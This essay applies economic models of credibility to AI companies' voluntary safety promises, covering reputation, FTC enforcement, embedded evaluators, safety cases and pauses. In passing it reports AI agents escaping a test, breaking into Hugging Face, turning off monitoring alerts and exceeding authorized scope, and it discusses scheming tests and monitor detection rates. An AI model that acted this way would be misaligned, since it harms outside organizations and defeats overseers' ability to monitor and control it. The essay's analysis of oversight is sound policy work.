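Rivals can respond to a broken safety promise by relaxing their own safety standards. Firms in a cartel punish each other this way, but when AI companies do it, much of the harm falls on the public. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones. But version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, so a careful rival has a little influence.

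### A record of partly kept promises

Anthropic has kept some of its promises. It put its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons into effect in May 2025, as its policy required, and by April 2026 it had met two of the goals it set in February. The policy's version history also lists small failures. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the deadline to six months.

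In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and her co-authors wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

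A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero on this rubric, so the low marks may partly reflect secrecy. A company with a high score can also still run its tests badly. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and the next year its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts graded them in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 edition no company got more than a C+, and that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving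 the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

The best grade in both 2025 editions was a C+, so a reader who looked only at the top grade would not learn that four leading companies had since weakened their promises. A nonprofit that campaigns for slower development may also attract reviewers who agree with it.

The grades also give customers little to act on. Someone who stops trusting a currency can often move savings into another one, but when no company scores above a C+, a customer who wants a much safer supplier has none to switch to.

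### When the customer is on the plane

Reputation should enforce safety much more easily in air travel than in AI. Crashes are public, investigators usually establish the cause, and passengers who avoid a dangerous airline protect their own lives. Yet passengers have reacted weakly. In a 1988 study of American airlines, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found little or no fall in demand after crashes that happened before 1978, when the government deregulated fares and routes. They found signs of a fall after deregulation, but from only a few crashes. A serious crash cost the airline's shareholders about 1 percent of the value of their shares, much less than the total harm.

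Other studies suggest that the market does punish airlines somewhat. In 1989, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its fault but not after others, and that more expensive insurance explained part of the fall. In 1998, Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal found that rivals did better after a crash the more their routes overlapped with those of the airline involved, as would be expected if some passengers switched.

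Passengers may respond weakly because they assume that regulators keep every airline safe, and so see a crash as bad luck. This is reasonable, since regulators can ground an airline, as they did with ValuJet after a crash in Florida killed 110 people in 1996. ValuJet was flying again within a few months, and the next year it merged with a smaller airline and took its name, AirTran. AI customers have no such regulator to rely on, and most of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe are not customers.

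*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to study how users' trust and developers' care affect each other. Developers choose between safe and unsafe AI, and safe AI costs more to make. Some users always adopt a developer's product, some never do, and others check it and stop using it if it was unsafe. Some who check come to trust the developer after several good experiences and then check only occasionally. The paper treats trust as checking less often, because checking takes time or money.

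Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 1 per user per round, the game lasts ten rounds and nobody fines unsafe developers. A safe developer makes 3 per round from every user. An unsafe developer makes 4 per round from a user who never checks, but a user who checks brings in 4 once and then nothing, or 0.4 per round on average. Safety is therefore more profitable if more than about 28 percent of users check.

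If every developer is safe, checking is wasted effort, so users gradually stop. Once fewer than 28 percent of them check, unsafe developers earn more and others copy them. A fine larger than the cost of safety would remove this temptation, even if users never checked. It would not help if users had already given up on the technology, because a developer with no customers only loses money by paying for safety. Bashir and colleagues find that the game can settle into unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that nearly everyone uses, or safe AI that nearly everyone uses. The safe outcome requires fines above the cost of safety and checking that is easy enough for users to keep doing it occasionally.

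Users in this game can find out whether a product was unsafe, and an unsafe product harms the person using it. These assumptions fit errors in legal research or computer code, where a careful customer can discover the fault and leave. They do not fit a model that could help a stranger make a weapon, because customers would not discover that danger by checking their own results.

### What governments did after the 2026 incidents

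Governments can do much more to an AI developer than its customers can. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because it feared that hostile actors could get around their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and that both models were available again to their intended users by the start of July. Anthropic had not broken a promise, and the administration acted on its own view of the danger.

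After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, investigated both companies. News of the inquiry came a day after technology leaders signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and demanded records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and officials also intended to question senior executives under oath (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

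The request for marketing materials matters because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers. It has sued for years over privacy policies, which companies write themselves, as they do safety promises. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue. Such suits can make a company pay for breaking a voluntary promise, although Facebook's share price rose on the day the size of the penalty leaked.

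A safety framework might work in the same way. If a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and secretly skips a test, the commission could argue that the company deceived its customers. The commission would have to show that the claim mattered to them, which may be difficult for a promise meant to protect the public. A company that announces a change before acting on it has probably not deceived anyone. The law therefore encourages companies to withdraw promises openly instead of breaking them secretly, which is an improvement, but it also encourages them to promise less. Anthropic's new safety roadmap consists of public goals that the company says are not "hard commitments".

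Courts could also give voluntary promises some force. Wildeford explains that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers adopt can become the standard of reasonable care. However, if the leading developers all weaken a promise, it becomes harder to argue that a careful company would have kept it.

Political will is less certain. CBS News cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but notes that President Trump has resisted calls to slow it down. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House task force that seems to focus more on American leadership in AI than on regulation. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm if an agent they instruct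 in a cybersecurity test hacks someone.

The day before the subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws over young people's safety and mental health, according to The News International. California's November lawsuit is more directly about the company's loss of control over its agents. Courts will take some time to decide whether any of this costs OpenAI much.

### Companies that punish each other

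After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The industry's chief executives see the grades, but the public does not. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the annual meeting where the executives learn how their plants compare. An executive whose plant has done badly has to sit among people who understand what the grade means and whose opinion he cares about.

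The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer does this to protect its own money, just as a wage-setter asks for a raise to protect his pay.

Utilities have strong reasons to care about each other's plants. Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry, and under federal law every reactor owner may have to contribute more than $100 million per reactor if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share embarrassing details without losing customers to each other. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, although regulators were also demanding more from plants in those years.

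Pressure from other companies was not always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the chief executive and the president left in 1988. The industry's inspectors also failed to catch the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse before it became dangerous.

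*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models companies that can punish each other. Two teams race towards a large prize, and either can go faster by skipping precautions, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping precautions makes a team 50 percent faster, both teams tend to be careful when the risk of disaster is above 78 percent, and both are better off skipping precautions when it is below 33 percent. In between, they would do better if both were careful, but they tend to skip precautions anyway.

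A government could punish every team that skips precautions, but this would also stop teams from taking risks worth taking, and nobody may know the true risk in advance. Han and colleagues propose letting teams promise each other to be careful and punishing only those that break the promise. A team that refuses to promise can do as it likes, but the other team then stops being careful too. This produces good results across the range of risks they study, provided that either the other team or an outside institution punishes teams that promise and cheat.

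Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy resembles this arrangement, since the company says it will adopt its strongest safeguards if its rivals do, but the policy lacks the punishment. In the model, a team that cheats loses speed. It is hard to see how Anthropic or OpenAI could slow the other down without a contract that allows it or a regulator that enforces one.

AI companies share some of the consequences of each other's failures. The FTC sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a disaster at one company could lead to strict rules for all. But the companies compete for the same customers, so a system for grading their safety would require them to show their problems to the rivals best able to exploit them. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, shares research and good practice but was not set up to grade its members.

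Insurers are a possible substitute, and Han and colleagues mention them as indirect enforcers of voluntary standards. An insurer could require an inspection before covering a developer and charge more if the results were bad. But in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which would leave them no reason to assess the excluded risk.

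People need to see a breach to punish it, but seeing it is not enough. *The Voluntary Brake*, by the commentator theaimonitor, makes this argument about Anthropic's new reports, which may tell outsiders a good deal about a danger without giving anyone the authority to stop a release. INPO's secret grades can cost a badly run plant money, while a C+ on the public AI Safety Index carries no penalty. The AI industry depends on governments to punish harm that falls mainly on outsiders. The FTC's power to act against deception is probably the closest thing the industry has to an enforcement mechanism for voluntary promises, but it applies to promises broken while still in force, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before it ever had to keep it.

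## Promises about conduct that outsiders can check

An AI developer cannot show the public a disaster it prevented, but it can promise to publish test reports, let inspectors in or hold back a model. If it keeps these promises for years, people might come to trust it, as they trust a central bank after years of low inflation. Atkeson and Kehoe likewise preferred a promise about the exchange rate because people can see the rate.

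### The promises that are easiest to see

A promise about conduct needs to be transparent, so that outsiders can tell whether the company kept it, and tight, so that keeping it makes a disaster less likely. Few of the usual AI safety promises meet both conditions.

| Promise | Can outsiders tell whether the company kept it? | Does keeping it make a disaster less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report before each release | Yes, on the day | Only indirectly |
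| Let outside testers try a model before release | Yes, if the testers confirm it | Somewhat |
| Apply a named safeguard at a named threshold | Partly, since the company usually judges the threshold | Yes, if both are well chosen |
| Pause releases | Partly, since a pause can look like a slow project | Yes, for misuse by customers |
| Pause training and internal use | Hardly at all | Yes, while the pause lasts |

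A company can publish an honest report about a dangerous model and release the model the same day. Keeping a promise to publish reports therefore does little to build a company's reputation, though breaking it can damage that reputation. Suppose a careful developer publishes its reports on time 99 percent of the time and a careless one 95 percent. A report published on time multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by only 1.04, while a late or missing one multiplies the odds that it is careless by five.

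Access for outside testers is a little better. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. But until recently outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

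Safeguards that apply at a threshold relate more directly to safety, but outsiders may not know when a model has crossed the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and added in the private version, which METR read, that the true factor might well be above 2.

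METR could not settle the question either. Its main estimate, based on test scores, was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. If a company had promised a new safeguard once progress doubled in speed, it could have argued either that the doubling had happened or that it hadn't.

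Pausing is the most direct precaution, but a pause that outsiders can see does not always help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a pause in releases would not have stopped them. A pause in testing would have stopped them, but only OpenAI's staff could have confirmed that testing had paused.

Outsiders can easily check documents and dates, but a careless company can produce these with almost as little effort as a careful one. Most of what makes a model safe is private, sometimes for good reason, since publishing exactly how a filter works would help people get around it. Outsiders can judge a central bank's conduct more easily because interest rates are public and strongly affect inflation.

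### Rewriting a vague pledge

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. For the third layer, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

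It is hard to imagine a company breaking this promise. It has no deadline, and a company that intends its controls to do very little can truthfully report that they operate as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. A stricter version might read:

> By June 30, 2027, the company will post on its website a report by an outside auditor that has done no other paid work for the company since 2025. Between January and May 2027, the auditor will secretly plant 200 examples of forbidden behavior in the records that the company's monitoring system checks. The report will state how many examples the system flagged within a day and list every access request the company refused. If the system flags fewer than 190, or if no report appears by the deadline, the company will stop running unreleased models with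 access to software tools until a new report shows that the system flagged at least 190. The company may change this promise only by posting the new version a year before it takes effect.

Anyone could check the website on July 1 to see whether the company had kept the first part of its promise. Passing would also be evidence of good monitoring. Monitoring that catches 98 percent of such behavior would almost certainly pass, while monitoring that catches 90 percent would pass less than one time in a hundred. The better monitoring is about 120 times as likely to pass. It could take centuries to tell a careful developer from a careless one by counting years without a disaster.

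The last sentence is based on a proposal by Kydland and Prescott, who wanted monetary rules to take effect only after a two-year delay. A company that has to give a year's notice cannot withdraw a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Under such a clause, Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, would have stayed in force until February 2027.

The rewritten pledge still has gaps. Outsiders could not see whether a company that failed had stopped running its unreleased models, so the auditor would have to confirm that too. The auditor can plant only the kinds of misbehavior it thinks of, and a capable model might do something that leaves no such record. The pledge also covers only one safeguard, so a company could pass with excellent monitoring but poor security for its model weights.

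### Inspectors inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" and check whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

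METR was already examining Anthropic under an earlier arrangement. Brinsa writes that from August 12 to October 29 METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the overall acceleration.

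This is the best evidence so far that inspection can work. An outside body read a company's private records, publicly disagreed with what the company had published, and said the company might have crossed one of its own thresholds. But readers could not check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

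OpenAI began its program on November 16 by announcing agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

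| Inspector | What it can see | What it may publish | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Scores and training data on unreleased models, staff interviews | Its conclusions, with evidence that Anthropic may redact | Published two reports on November 5 |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic appointed it | Not settled when Anthropic appointed it | Appointed |
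| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff, for four months | Two reports, with limits on evidence from staff | Pilot announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Findings on released models only | Due to start in early December |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever each company agrees to | No duty to publish, since their reports go to a board committee | OpenAI counts its pilots towards the accord |

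These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody in the program can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

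Employees may in any case be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage others from telling an inspector about a skipped test.

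The public learns of a breach only if the inspector sees the evidence, recognizes it and can publish it. If each step has a one-in-two chance, the public learns of one breach in eight, or 12.5 percent. In the inflation example, permanent distrust could enforce a promise of zero inflation as long as people noticed at least 11 percent of breaches, so this inspector would be just good enough. If the chance of publishing fell to one in three, people would learn of only 8 percent of breaches, and the lowest inflation rate that could be credibly promised would rise to 0.9 percent. Nobody knows the real chances, but these hypothetical ones illustrate how quickly small restrictions add up.

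Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, so if Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar internal model, it could not tell the public. The safety committee of OpenAI's board would find out, because it receives the complete report. Unlike customers and voters, the committee can act on what it reads, but it answers to the organization whose promises are in question.

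Inspectors are at least allowed to describe what they could not do. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees said (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This makes silence less useful to a company, since a published refusal shows that it is withholding something. But outsiders can't tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or hiding a failure, so they can't simply assume the worst.

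The companies had wanted more control than this. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as October 5. Amodei had said the previous month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without that control. Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to it. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

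Lack of time also limits what outsiders can check. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The six-week and four-month pilots are a clear improvement.

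None of these inspectors can stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that companies also need a duty to fix what evaluators find, or the evaluations may become a "checkbox exercise". A law could impose that duty. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Companies could not drop an audit required by law as Anthropic dropped its pledge, but nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, and developers will probably have replaced today's models several times before the first one.

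### Arguments that outsiders can attack

A company might also promise to explain why it believes a model is safe. Engineers call such an explanation a safety case. It starts with a claim, such as "this oil platform is safe enough to operate", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can examine. Britain required safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

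Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that developers should be able to make about any frontier model:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer's control.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would have detected any reasoning that led to such an attempt.

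Critics can challenge each claim separately, but the third depends heavily on the fourth. If monitoring catches nine attempts in ten, a model that made three attempts would almost certainly have been caught at least once. If it catches one in ten, a model could make twenty attempts and still have a 12 percent chance of never being caught. An empty record is therefore good evidence only if the monitoring works, so a critic who doubts the third claim should start by testing the monitors.

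One clear counterexample can also refute a claim. OpenAI's agents turned off some of its monitoring alerts in October, which could count against the third claim for whichever model the agents were using. A developer that published such claims for every model would build up a record of how many held up, with new evidence every few months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators organize their work around checking a developer's claims and then report publicly.

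The weakness of safety cases is that the company writes them. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, its manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, had treated the safety case as paperwork, and had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, had supported the work without examining it properly.

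A safety case for AI would face the same danger, since the people writing it would work for the company that had already spent a great deal to build the product. A safety case is more useful if someone who wants to find mistakes reads it. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety-case documents, but a public version would let rivals, academics and journalists look for mistakes too.

### What a pause reveals

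A company can also show that it is careful by giving something up. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its most capable models, along with other work in which those models could use software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

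In Barro's model, people learn what type of policymaker they have when it resists a temptation that a weak one would probably have given in to. A pause should similarly show that a company is careful if careless companies would not copy it. Suppose pausing wins any company trust worth $1 billion, and a careful company also values the danger it avoids at $2 billion. Only the careful company would then gain from a pause that costs between $1 billion and $3 billion.

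| Cost of the pause | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Pauses | Pauses |
| $2 billion | Pauses | Does not pause |
| $4 billion | Does not pause | Does not pause |

Outsiders can learn whether a company is careful only from the $2 billion pause, because it costs more than the trust it wins. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI probably had more to gain than usual from looking careful, since customers, lawmakers and regulators were watching. If the trust were worth $3 billion, a careless company would also spend $2 billion to win it, and outsiders couldn't use the pause to distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

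Outsiders also do not know how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. GPT-6.1 Astra was an awkward product as well as a possible danger, because few businesses want to let an agent into their systems if it may exceed its instructions. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. If a careful company would shelve such a model nine times in ten and a careless one six times in ten, then seeing the model shelved should move an outsider from even odds that the company is careful to odds of only 3 to 2. Several pauses would be stronger evidence, but less so if they were all responses to the embarrassing events of the same summer.

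Still, the decision shows that OpenAI's tests found the problem and that the result reached someone who had the power to stop the release and used it. A company with poor tests would have missed the problem and might have released the model in good faith. People who treat every cancelled release as proof of danger may therefore mistakenly trust the company that tested least carefully.

A company can make its restraint easier to interpret by saying beforehand what would cause a pause and what would end it. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't tell when that condition has been met. If the condition were a number, such as 190 planted examples out of 200, an inspector could confirm that the pause was necessary and that it ended for the stated reason. The inspector could also use computing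 records to check that the company had stopped training, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

### Who judges the inspectors

Inspection may not solve the problem, because a public that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones may be no better at judging inspectors. An inspector who finds nothing wrong may have examined a safe company or may not have looked hard.

Auditors and credit rating agencies have long faced this problem, and reputation has not always kept them honest. In 2000 Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts, and Andersen had stopped auditing public companies by the end of 2002. The prospect of such a severe punishment had not prevented the failure. Rating agencies suffered less. The government's inquiry into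 the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded, yet Moody's remains one of the three agencies that dominate the market.

Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet asked in 2009 whether concern for reputation could keep rating agencies honest. In their model, it does so only if an agency earns enough of its income from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency sometimes inflates ratings, because the fees are worth more to it than the trust it risks.

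*Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2018) models a monitor, such as an auditor, that a company hires to catch a manager who may manipulate the accounts. Nobody can see how much effort the monitor makes. A good monitor always catches manipulation, while an ordinary one catches it only with effort. Undetected manipulation sometimes causes a public loss, which proves that the monitor is not good. A year without a loss proves little, because the monitor may have caught the manager or been lucky.

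The manager's behavior depends on the monitor's reputation. If x is the chance the manager gives to the monitor being good, and a is the effort expected of an ordinary one, on a scale from 0 to 1, the manager manipulates by an amount:

m = (1 − x)(1 − a)

An ordinary monitor with a very good reputation can do little work, because its reputation already deters the manager. If the manager is 90 percent sure that the monitor is good and expects no effort from an ordinary one, an ordinary monitor that does no work is exposed by a loss only a tenth as often as losses occur with no monitor. A monitor with a very poor reputation may also stop working, because it has little business left to protect. When the work is moderately burdensome, only monitors with middling reputations make an effort.

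This is a warning about relying on one or two admired evaluators. A developer that feared METR would behave better while METR was watching, so a lack of visible problems would reveal little about how hard METR was working. Serious AI accidents are also rarer than accounting scandals, so a lazy inspector could go undetected for much longer. But METR's staff presumably chose the work because they worry about the danger, a motive that Marinovic and Szydlowski's monitor lacks.

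In the model, publishing more about the inspectors can backfire. If a regulator reveals what it knows about a monitor's quality at once, or after a fixed delay, the monitor no longer has a reputation to work for. The regulator does better by releasing information at random times. American law treats auditors differently. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, finds defects in an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps them private unless the firm fails to fix them within a year.

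Other reforms do not depend on reputation. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested one with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

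AI inspection has few of these protections. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites.

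METR and Transluce do not accept payment from the companies for these assessments, but both depend on the companies for access, and METR gets free use of their models. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, just as a strict rating agency may lose customers to a lenient one. Assigning evaluators at random would remove much of this pressure, but the companies would have to admit evaluators they had not chosen.

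The public could judge inspectors more easily than it can judge developers, because someone could plant flaws in a model and count how many an inspector finds. If a good inspector finds 80 percent of planted flaws and a poor one finds 40 percent, the good one is 28 times as likely to find eight out of ten. Two inspectors could also examine the same model separately and compare their findings, as the second team did in Gujarat. OpenAI has hired four assessors but has given them mostly different questions, so there will be few chances to check their reports against each other.
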